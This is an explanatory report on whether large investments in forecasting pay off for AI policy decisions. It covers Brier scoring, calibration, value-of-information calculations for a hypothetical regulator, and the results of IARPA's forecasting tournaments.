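# Returns to large investments in forecasting for AI policy decisions

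## What a forecasting budget pays for and how accuracy is measured

Forecasting here means putting a probability on a future event, writing it down, and later checking it against what happened. For example, a forecaster might say, "There is a 30% chance that a publicly available AI model passes this hacking test before July." "AI cyber risk is growing" is too vague to count as a forecast because no later event could show it wrong. Governments, AI companies and foundations pay for forecasts because they have to decide on rules and safeguards before they know what AI systems will be able to do.

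Several decisions of 2026 depend on forecasts of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, outlines legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves. One such limit is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Choosing a length requires forecasting how much the new model would speed up research and how long people need to find out what is wrong with it. Amodei writes that models cannot yet build their successors unaided but could become capable of it "in the near future", a forecast too vague to score.

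Capability thresholds raise the same problem. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's call for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching gains in safety. Whoever sets the threshold has to forecast what a model at that level could do in the wrong hands and, because safeguards take time to build, when the first such model will arrive. The horizon, or time between a forecast and the event it concerns, ranges from weeks for a waiting period to years for a law.

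### Where the money goes

Before anyone can forecast, somebody has to write a question that names an event, a date and the source that will settle it, which is harder than it sounds. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company analyses, of which 1,499 passed the checks. Establishing the answers also takes time. An expert who did this carefully, with AI assistance, needed an average of 13 minutes per question, which would come to about 325 hours for all 1,499. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions should have been cancelled, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, a leading public forecasting platform.

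Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, calls question writing "a key bottleneck" in its record of a $356,000 grant to automate the work. Even a well-formed question may not help anyone make a decision. Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to decisions as a secondary quality of a question, which is reasonable for testing AI systems, but people who fund forecasting for policy have to put it first.

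Forecasters cost little to hire. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* offered $200 a month in 2025 for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour. At that rate, fifty forecasters would cost $120,000 a year. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a large forecasting tournament in 2010. According to the government case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, participants on the winning team received a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, and many of them spent dozens of hours a week on it. But four of the five competing teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people, because forecasting took about an hour a week, week after week.

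Aggregation combines many forecasts into one, and the simplest method is an unweighted average. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, the combined forecast is 70%. When one person's forecast is too high and another's is too low, averaging partly cancels their errors, which is the reason to pay for many forecasters instead of a single adviser.

Institutions cost far more than forecasters. Most of the public prices come from the grant records of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its records list development grants of $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million to Metaculus, a platform on which people enter and compare forecasts. Another record lists $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI capabilities and their economic effects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists $10,080,000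 over three years for a standing research organization.

Data collection is a separate expense, since forecasters can only extend a trend that someone has measured. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces a record of $4,132,488 over two years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in machine learning. Much of this spending is fixed, because a platform costs about the same to build whether it hosts ten useful questions or a thousand.

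AI forecasters are language models that follow a set procedure and usually have search tools. Part of their cost can be stated as a price per question, which depends heavily on which expenses are counted. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with research tools cost $5.85 per forecast, or $3.90 when it could reuse its notes from earlier forecasts. In *OracleProto* (2026), 96,299 forecasting calls to various models cost $949.50, or about one cent each, excluding search charges and the cost of the filtering that kept later news from leaking into the test. The cost per query also excludes the cost of developing the system, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) advises evaluators to report the two separately.

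### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Here are three invented questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new model pass a given hacking test by June? | 80% | Yes (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
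| Does the legislature pass a given AI bill this year? | 30% | No (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Does an AI company report a serious incident by September? | 60% | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The average is 0.49 divided by 3, or about 0.163. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect record and 1 for being completely certain and wrong every time. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so this forecaster did better than that. If the forecaster had put the incident at 90%, that squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average would have risen to about 0.313, which is worse than always saying 50% even though the other two forecasts were decent.

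Three questions show almost nothing about a forecaster's skill, because each event either happens or doesn't, and only once. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to distinguish a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one.

The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were playing the scoring system instead of predicting the weather, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but announces q. The score to expect is then

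(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term vanishes only when q equals p, so saying anything other than what one believes makes the expected score worse. The second term remains even for a perfectly honest forecaster whose probabilities are right, and only better information about the event can shrink it. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the one-sided score, and all the figures here are one-sided.)

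### Calibration, and telling likely events from unlikely ones

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Brier's paper includes a set of 85 rain forecasts that fail this test badly. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones but assigned the wrong probabilities. Anyone with a record of their past forecasts can easily correct for this by reading their "90%" as "50%".

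Forecasts can also be well calibrated but uninformative, and this failure is much more expensive. If 29% of the questions in a set come out yes and a forecaster answers "29%" to every one, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. They lack refinement, or resolution, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes calibration as a lack of systematic mistakes and resolution as a high information content.

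The Brier score can be split the same way. The calculation groups forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compares each bin's average forecast with how often its events happened. The score equals the calibration error, minus the refinement, plus a term that depends only on how common "yes" is in the question set. Bosse and colleagues did this for several 2025 models on their own questions, 29% of which resolved yes. The three models below used the same research notes, so the differences between them reflect judgment rather than better searching. The top row is a calculation for comparison.

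| Forecaster | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 29% | 0 | 0 | 0.207 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.134 |

GPT-5 Mini is slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scores worse because it is worse at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Eliminating GPT-5's calibration error would improve its score from 0.149 to 0.131. Any further improvement has to come from knowing more about the particular events or reasoning better about what is already known. A vendor who advertises only excellent calibration may be selling forecasts like those in the top row of the table.

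### More accurate than what?

If a forecasting team reports that it has become 50% more accurate, its Brier score might have fallen from 0.20 to 0.10 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

Halving a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.10 reflects a much larger change in probabilities than halving it from 0.02 to 0.01. A calibrated forecaster who gives the likelier outcome the same probability p on every question has an expected score of p(1 − p), so we can calculate p from the score. The first halving corresponds to a rise in p from about 72% to 89%, or from a lean to a strong expectation, while the second corresponds to a rise from about 98% to 99%.

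The second change could still matter a great deal if the remaining 1% or 2% is a catastrophe, but the score alone cannot show that anyone's skill improved. If 2% of the events in a question set happen, a forecaster who says "2%" every time scores 0.0196 without knowing anything about any particular case. If 1% of the events in next year's set happen, saying "1%" every time scores 0.0099, so the team's error roughly halves only because the questions changed. Many of the AI questions that worry governments most concern rare disasters, so even an uninformed forecaster would get tiny, impressive-looking scores on them.

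The remedy is to compare the forecaster's score with that of a baseline, a simple method that answers the same questions. Brier gives an example of ten rain forecasts, on which the forecaster scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, and the forecaster removed about 55% of that error. This baseline has an unrealistic advantage, since nobody knows in advance that it will rain three times in ten. If a climate record had suggested 20% instead, a constant forecast at that level would have scored 0.22.

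A harder baseline can make a measured gain much smaller. The headline gain in the case study of the IARPA tournament is relative to the unweighted average of a group of forecasters. That average is harder to beat than always answering 50%, but much easier to beat than the best method the same money could have bought. Xu et al. also call for a comparison of that last kind, against the strongest low-cost baseline at the same operating point.

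Scores from different question sets should not be compared. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites results from ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, on which superforecasters (people selected for a top record in earlier tournaments) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. Lower scores are better. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.134 came from different questions, so we can't tell from these scores whether it forecasts better or worse than the public.

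### From money to a better outcome

Forecasts that beat a fair baseline may still not benefit the buyer. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match events, from their value, meaning the benefit that decision-makers get from using them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Murphy also reports that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, so an improvement in quality may not bring a proportional increase in value.

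A forecasting budget pays off only if the money makes forecasts more accurate, the added accuracy changes a decision, and the changed decision leads to a better outcome. Each step needs its own evidence. Brier scores compared with a baseline can show that the money improved accuracy. Showing that a forecast changed a decision requires a record of what the decision-maker intended to do before seeing it. To show that the new decision led to a better outcome, someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

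Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund has supported platforms, tournaments and research on methods, as well as projects that promote the use of forecasts in high-stakes decisions. Some grants try to tie forecasts to decisions from the start. Open Philanthropy gave $358,850 to the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" capability evaluations, tests whose results would signal that an AI system has reached a dangerous level of ability. If a company has agreed beforehand that a given test result triggers a given safeguard, it can use a forecast of when that result will arrive to estimate how long it has to get the safeguard ready.

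Anthropic's waiting period shows how spending on forecasts can fail to produce a return at any of the links. Suppose a funder pays for forecasts of how much a new model will speed up the building of the next one. The forecasts may turn out no better than extending the recent trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, and anyone can extrapolate from that for free. Or the forecasts may be excellent, but the wait may stay at 14 days because of pressure from investors, which The Straits Times connects to the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90. Or Anthropic may lengthen the wait to 60 days, but its staff may find nothing new in the extra weeks.

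## Working out what a better forecast is worth to a decision

Decision theory offers a way to value a forecast by the decisions it changes. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much it should pay a spy to learn the lowest competing bid. He calculated the company's expected profit without the spy, then its expected profit if it learned the rival's bid and either bid just below it or, if that bid was below its own costs, stayed out. The company should pay at most the difference.

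Governments considering safeguards mostly weigh costs, so it helps to write the calculation in costs. Let c(a, s) be the cost of taking action a when the true state of the world is s, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then

value of perfect information = minₐ E[c(a, s)] − E[minₐ c(a, s)].

The first term is the expected cost of the best action chosen in ignorance. In the second term the decision-maker learns s before choosing, so the cheapest action can differ from case to case. A real forecast reveals only a signal y, such as a warning or the absence of one, and the decision-maker does the best they can with it:

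value of imperfect information = minₐ E[c(a, s)] − E[minₐ E[c(a, s) | y]].

Neither value can fall below zero, because anyone can ignore a forecast. No forecast can be worth more than perfect information, so the value of perfect information gives a quick upper limit on what to pay for a forecast.

### A regulator and a $1 billion safeguard

Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs $1 billion. If a dangerous AI capability arrives this year, it will cause $4 billion in damage without the safeguard and none with it. Before seeing any forecast, the regulator puts the chance of arrival at 20%, which is called the prior. These numbers are invented.

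Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × $4 billion, or $800 million. That is less than the safeguard's $1 billion cost, so the regulator waits. At a probability p, waiting has an expected cost of $4 billion × p, so the safeguard becomes cheaper once p exceeds 25%. This threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Weather forecasters use the same rule. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, advises users to protect themselves whenever the probability exceeds this cost-loss ratio.

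With a perfect forecast, the regulator would buy the safeguard only in the 20% of cases where the capability arrives, at an expected cost of $200 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $800 million minus $200 million, or $600 million. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer treat the value of information together with opportunity loss, the gap between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. Waiting costs $3 billion more than buying the safeguard if the capability arrives and is the best choice otherwise, so the expected opportunity loss is also $600 million.

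### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

Real warning systems miss some arrivals and give some false alarms. Suppose a system has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Over 1,000 years like this one, the capability arrives in 200, and the system warns of 140 of those arrivals and misses 60. In the other 800 years it gives 160 false alarms. So 140 of its 300 warnings are right, and a warning raises the probability of arrival from 20% to 47%. That is above 25%, so the regulator acts on the warning.

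A regulator that acts on every warning buys 300 safeguards for $300 billion and suffers 60 unprotected losses totaling $240 billion. That comes to $540 billion over 1,000 years, or $540 million a year, compared with $800 million a year for always waiting. The warnings are therefore worth $260 million a year before subtracting what they cost, assuming the regulator acts on them.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a warning | Probability after no warning | Expected cost ($ million) | Value of the warnings ($ million) |
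|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% | 800 | 0 |
| 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% | 540 | 260 |
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% | 300 | 500 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 200 | 600 |

The system in the top row is better than guessing, since it warns more often when the capability is coming than when it isn't. But its warnings raise the probability only to 24%, at which the regulator should still wait. Acting on them would mean 420 safeguards and 100 unprotected losses per 1,000 years. That would cost $820 million a year, $20 million more than having no warning system.

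The last column can be calculated more quickly from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Each hit saves $3 billion and is possible 20% of the time, while each false alarm wastes $1 billion and is possible the other 80%. The value in millions is therefore 600H − 800F, or zero if that is negative. *Predictability and economic value* gives a general version of this formula, which expresses the value as a share of what perfect information would be worth. The three useful systems score 43%, 67% and 83% on this measure. Palmer and Richardson point out that a user can convert such a share back into money by multiplying it by the benefit of a perfect forecast.

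Murphy distinguished the quality of a forecast from its value. The Brier score measures quality, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, notes that it ignores the rule people will use to act on the probabilities. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters, Ana and Ben, advise the regulator. Ana announces 0% in one year out of six and 24% in the rest. Ben announces 12% in half the years and 28% in the other half. Ana has the better (lower) score, 0.152 against 0.154, but her forecasts never exceed 25%, so they never change the regulator's decision. Ben's 28% forecasts do, which saves the regulator an average of $60 million a year.

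The Brier score is a better guide to a forecast's value when the forecast has many users. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the improvement in Brier score over a baseline equals the forecast's overall value if users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An even spread may be a tolerable approximation for a weather service, whose users include farmers and airports. A forecaster who works for one regulator with one threshold should care most about accuracy near that threshold.

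### Why a little information can be worthless

Suppose the false-alarm rate stays at 40% and more spending raises only the hit rate. When the hit rate is also 40%, the warnings carry no information. Raising it to about 53% is worth nothing, and each percentage point after that is worth $6 million. A funder whose small pilot changed no decisions may have improved the forecasts, but not by enough to reach this kind of threshold.

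In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds essentially no value. If larger amounts are worth something, then over some range each additional unit must be worth more than the one before. Economists call this a nonconcavity. A sensible buyer therefore won't buy small quantities of information, and a small drop in its price can take the buyer from buying none to buying a lot.

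*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions for the original theorem. There must be finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals, and an index of information quality that starts at zero, where signals are pure noise. The probability of each signal must change smoothly as quality rises from zero. There must also be a best decision that changes continuously with quality and is the same for every signal when quality is zero.

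The theorem covers more than yes-or-no choices. Suppose the regulator is setting the length of a waiting period, and the loss grows with the square of the error in days. A forecast that moves the best length by two days, up or down, prevents four times as much loss as one that moves it by one day. Evidence half as strong is therefore worth a quarter as much, and very weak evidence is worth almost nothing, even though it always changes the decision a little.

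Chade and Schlee show that changing the units used to measure the amount of information can't remove this problem, provided that even the first bit of information costs something. But they also found that the result fails in several situations that matter to a buyer.

It can fail when the prior is exactly at the threshold, because then any evidence can change the decision. The 50/40 warning system is worth nothing at our regulator's prior of 20%, but it would be worth $75 million if the prior were 25%.

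It also fails when evidence is rare but conclusive. Suppose a leaked test result surfaces in only 1% of the years when the capability arrives, and never in other years. This leak is about as informative as the 50/40 warnings by a standard measure, the average reduction in entropy. Yet the leak is worth $6 million a year and the warnings are worth nothing, because a leak, when it appears, makes it certain that the capability will arrive that year.

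Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, builds on this difference. If a buyer always gets the kind of information most useful for the decision, the first unit has positive value and no later unit is worth more than an earlier one. But if the buyer gets the least useful kind, the first units are worthless from almost any prior. This suggests spending a small budget on evidence that could settle a question, such as a direct test of a model, before spending it on many vague impressions that each shift the probability by a point or two. The information a real buyer gets will usually fall between these two extremes.

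Another exception comes from sample size, because the strength of averaged evidence grows with the square root of the number of independent observations. This can cancel the squaring in the waiting-period example and make the first observations valuable. In several economic models, returns therefore diminish from the start. Chade and Schlee conclude that a flat start requires strong conditions, but that it is hard to rule out increasing returns in general.

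An additional batch of data can be worth more or less than the one before it. *Using health technology assessment to set priority, inform target product profiles* estimates the value of collecting data on the cost of a new medical technology. In the base case, the second ten observations were worth about nine times as much as the first ten. In a scenario where the technology met its minimum acceptable target, the second ten were worth about a third as much as the first.

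### Why the last improvements are worth less

The regulator's returns shrink at the top of the table for a different reason. Each additional percentage point of hit rate is worth $6 million whether the system starts at 70% or 95%, but fewer errors are left to remove as the system improves. Going from 80/10 to 90/5 halves both the misses and the false alarms, and gains $100 million. Halving them again gains $50 million, and the next halving gains $25 million. If each halving costs $40 million, the regulator should pay for only the first two.

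Returns also diminish as data accumulates. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* calculates how much perfect information would still be worth after fitting a medical risk model to increasingly large samples from GUSTO-I, a big trial of heart-attack treatments. Larger samples brought smaller and smaller gains. With the full data and a decision threshold of 2%, perfect information would have added almost nothing. Chade and Schlee also cite a proof by Moscarini and Smith that, with finitely many actions and states, the value of additional independent observations must eventually fall.

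Extra accuracy may also take time. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, on toxicity tests for chemicals, weighs a test's duration along with its cost and the uncertainty it removes. Suppose our regulator can have a perfect forecast after three months or the 90/5 warning today, and the capability is equally likely to arrive in any month. In a quarter of the cases where the capability arrives, the damage is done before the perfect forecast is ready. The perfect forecast is therefore worth $450 million, less than the $500 million for the 90/5 warning.

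### How far the prior is from the threshold

The same warning system can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on the regulator's prior. Below a prior of 25%, the regulator waits unless warned. Above 25%, the regulator buys the safeguard by default, so a forecast helps only if it leads the regulator not to buy. The table below varies the prior while keeping the $1 billion safeguard and the $4 billion loss, with values in millions of dollars.

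| Prior | Choice without a forecast | 50/40 warnings | 70/20 warnings | 90/5 warnings | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | 0 | 0 | 88 | 150 |
| 10% | Wait | 0 | 30 | 225 | 300 |
| 20% | Wait | 0 | 260 | 500 | 600 |
| 25% | Either | 75 | 375 | 638 | 750 |
| 40% | Require the safeguard | 0 | 120 | 450 | 600 |
| 60% | Require the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| 80% | Require the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

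The 70/20 system is useful only for priors between about 9% and 47%, and the 50/40 system only for priors between 21% and 29%. A correct forecast of something everyone already expects has little value. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

The prior should already include whatever the regulator can learn for free. If extending a public trend line gives warnings as good as the 70/20 system, a paid service that achieves 80/10 is worth $140 million, not $400 million.

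### Missing options, disputed losses and catastrophes

So far the regulator has had two options. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* observes that what a government should pay for a spy's facts depends on its policy alternatives, and that adding one alternative can change the answer completely. Suppose the regulator can also spend $100 million on preparation, such as monitoring and an emergency plan, which limits the cost of an arrival to $1.5 billion. Preparing requires no forecast and has an expected cost of $100 million plus 0.2 × $1.5 billion, or $400 million, which is half the expected cost of waiting.

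Preparation also makes most of the forecasts less valuable. With the 70/20 system, preparing is cheaper than the full safeguard after a warning and cheaper than doing nothing after no warning. The regulator therefore prepares in either case, and the system's value falls from $260 million to zero. The value of the 90/5 system falls from $500 million to $100 million. Anyone who values a forecast without first looking for cheap measures that work under most outcomes will probably overpay for it. The calculation covers only the options people have thought of, and in a new field like AI policy that list is bound to be incomplete.

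People also disagree about losses. Suppose companies put the damage at $2 billion and their critics put it at $10 billion. The companies' threshold is 50%, so they would not support the safeguard even after a 70/20 warning, which raises the probability to 47%. The critics' threshold is 10%, so they would require the safeguard without a forecast. The 70/20 system is worth $100 million to them because the probability drops to 9% when there is no warning, and they can then do without the safeguard. An 80/10 system would lead both sides to the same decision every time, although it couldn't show who is right about the damage, because a warning raises the probability to 67% and the absence of one lowers it to 5%.

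Research on the size of the damage may be worth more than a better forecast, and our original regulator can use the same method to check. The expected value of partial perfect information is the most one could expect to gain by learning a single unknown, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains. If the damage is equally likely to be $2 billion or $6 billion, learning which is worth $100 million to the regulator, while learning whether the capability will arrive is worth $600 million. Intelligence agencies have long faced this kind of choice. In *A Value for Information*, a CIA article, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet missiles or the exact number of Soviet interceptors meant to stop American missiles.

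The prior may be in dispute as well. If advisers' estimates run from 10% to 30%, a cautious regulator might compare the options by their highest expected cost across that range and choose the lowest. This regulator would require the safeguard, which costs $1 billion, because waiting could have an expected cost of $1.2 billion. Following the 70/20 warnings would have an expected cost of at most $710 million, so they are worth $290 million to this regulator, slightly more than to the one who had settled on 20%. Whitmeyer proves that the result about well-chosen information still holds under this worst-case rule.

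When the potential loss is enormous, it is often better to buy the safeguard without waiting for a forecast. If the loss rises to $1 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.1%. With a prior of 20%, the regulator buys the safeguard immediately. Even the 90/5 system is worthless, because a year without a warning still carries a risk of almost 3%, well above the threshold. Perfect information would be worth $800 million, the expected saving on unnecessary safeguards. If a safeguard works and its cost is fixed, no forecast about whether it is needed can be worth more than that cost, however large the disaster.

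Forecasts matter again if the catastrophe is very unlikely. With a $1 trillion loss and a prior of 0.05%, a 90/5 warning raises the probability to only 0.9%, but that is well above the threshold for acting, and the system is worth about $400 million. More than 99 of every 100 warnings will be false. CAWCR writes that over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is very costly, as with fog at airports. It seems better for the forecaster to report 0.9% and for the regulator to act on it, because other readers of the forecast may have higher thresholds.

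The $400 million depends on a prior nobody can check. If the true chance is 0.005%, the warnings are worth nothing, and it would take many thousands of comparable years to tell that chance from the assumed one.

The ceiling on value also disappears if the size of the action can grow with confidence. Chade and Schlee model someone choosing the scale of an activity. Gains in the good state rise with scale without limit, but losses in the bad state grow with the square of the scale and eventually exceed those gains. As evidence for the good state accumulates, the person expands further, and each new observation is worth more than the last. A company deciding how widely to deploy an AI model is in a somewhat similar position, although the number of potential customers limits how far it can expand.

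## What the IARPA tournaments bought

IARPA funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program to get better forecasts of world events. Starting in 2011, five research teams forecast the same events. After two years, IARPA dropped all but the Good Judgment Project, which it funded until 2015. Good Judgment also ran randomized experiments on its forecasters, so ACE offers unusually good evidence on which parts of a forecasting budget improve accuracy.

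### Five teams and a benchmark

The call for proposals, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), offered each team one year of funding and up to three one-year extensions. To meet the targets, a team had to beat a benchmark by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. The benchmark was the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate group that the government recruited. IARPA warned that it would not renew funding for teams that offered "only minor enhancements" to existing methods.

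IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists the prime contractors as Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led Good Judgment, which was based at Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania.

The questions covered subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) counts 482 resolved questions over the four seasons, with a median length of 82 days. Teams submitted a new probability every day, and the score averaged all the days a question was open, so reaching the right answer earlier earned a better score.

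Good Judgment reached the final year's required accuracy by the end of the first year, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. After two years it had improved on the benchmark by more than the other four teams combined, and IARPA continued with Good Judgment alone. Eva Chen, who had worked on a losing team, told Popular Science that her team had concentrated on clever algorithms. Good Judgment trained its forecasters, put them in teams and tracked their records before applying any algorithm.

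All five teams had won their contracts in open competition, yet *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts Good Judgment 40% ahead of the others. A funder who could afford only one team and picked it at random would have had an 80% chance of missing the best one. Paying for several teams and dropping most of them is expensive, but it was probably worth it here.

### What "70% better" was measured against

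The official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that the program aimed for an improvement of "more than 50%" over the state of the art and achieved "more than 70%". Both figures are relative to the benchmark crowd. Tetlock and colleagues report a 60% improvement over a different baseline, the simple average of forecasts from Good Judgment's own control group, whose members worked alone and without training.

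The case study gives no Brier scores, so we can't convert its percentages directly. The fourth year's results suggest that nobody should read them as a 70% cut in error. (The figures here are half of those in Good Judgment's papers, which use Brier's original scale. Halving is only approximate for the minority of questions with more than two answers.)

In that year the superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.09. If that was 70% below the benchmark, the benchmark scored 0.30. Someone who knew only how often each answer came up would have scored about 0.305. The government's crowd would then have done barely better than that, which is hard to believe when Good Judgment's ordinary forecasters scored 0.125 on the same questions. The 70% figure may come from other questions or from a different way of averaging percentages.

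Atanasov and colleagues scored several combined forecasts on the same 136 questions, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Their main scoring rule gives partial credit for near misses when the possible answers have an order, so their scores are slightly lower than the ones above.

| Fourth year | Simple average | Weighted and extremized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams (430 people) | 0.114 | 0.102 |
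| Superforecaster teams (139 people) | 0.083 | 0.078 |

The best of these four forecasts has 0.036 points less error than the worst, a 32% reduction. For a calibrated forecaster who is equally sure on every question, that means assigning the likelier answer a probability of about 91% instead of 87%. The worst forecast is a harder baseline to beat than the control group in the 60% comparison, since the ordinary forecasters already worked in teams, but a buyer today could get such a crowd for little money.

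### An hour of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the experiments of the first two years. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Three groups got no training, three learned to build scenarios, and three took a course in probability. Within each set of three, people in one group worked alone, people in another worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and people in the third worked in teams of up to 25.

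The probability course took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Its effects lasted the whole season.

Trained forecasters had about 10% to 12% less error than untrained ones in the first two years and 6% or 7% less in the last two, a difference of 0.01 to 0.025 Brier points for an individual. The course grew over the years to include advice on political leaders and institutions, but the gain did not grow. In the fourth year, forecasts that people explained by comparing similar past cases were more accurate than average, while using the political advice made no measurable difference. People chose which advice to apply, so these fourth-year results are weaker evidence than the randomized comparison of trained and untrained forecasters, but they give a funder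 little reason to pay for a longer course.

### Teams

The second year's experiment compared people who worked alone with teams of up to 15, whose members shared news and argued about their reasons on a website. The table shows individuals' average Brier scores at different points during questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
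| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Teams did better than individuals at every stage. Psychologists had reason to expect the opposite, because people who talk to each other can copy each other's mistakes. In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts but not discuss them did better than people who couldn't see them, but worse than teams. So discussion seems to have helped more than seeing others' forecasts alone. Mellers and colleagues found that the teams' advantage remained after accounting for when people forecast and how often they updated.

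The benefits of training and teamwork overlap. For people in teams, the course helped in the middle of a question but not in the first or last week. A funder who already pays for teams should expect less than the advertised 10% gain from adding the course, although the shortfall hardly matters because the course takes only 45 minutes per person.

### Picking the best forecasters

At the end of the first year, Good Judgment put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12. Their scores did not fall back toward the average, although some of the experts the researchers consulted had expected this because they thought the high scores were luck. In the second year, these superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. For a decision-maker who needs time to prepare, those extra weeks could be more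 useful than the difference in average scores.

The tournament didn't assign superforecaster status at random, though, so the experiment can't separate the superforecasters' talent from everything else that changed. They had a flattering title, worked with other excellent forecasters, and put in much more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label. If effort explains much of the gap, a funder could close some of it by paying ordinary forecasters to update more often.

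Identifying good forecasters also takes a lot of data. Among ordinary forecasters, Atanasov and colleagues found that the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was only 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events. The market figure may be lower because one large bet can decide much of a trader's result for the season. Even so, the top traders later did about as well as the top forecasters from the polls.

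### Weighting and extremizing

The last improvement comes from how the forecasts are combined, so the forecasters don't have to do anything differently. Good Judgment's algorithm discarded old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then moved the average further from 50%. In the fourth year it used only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams. The most accurate forecaster got about 16 times as much weight as the median one.

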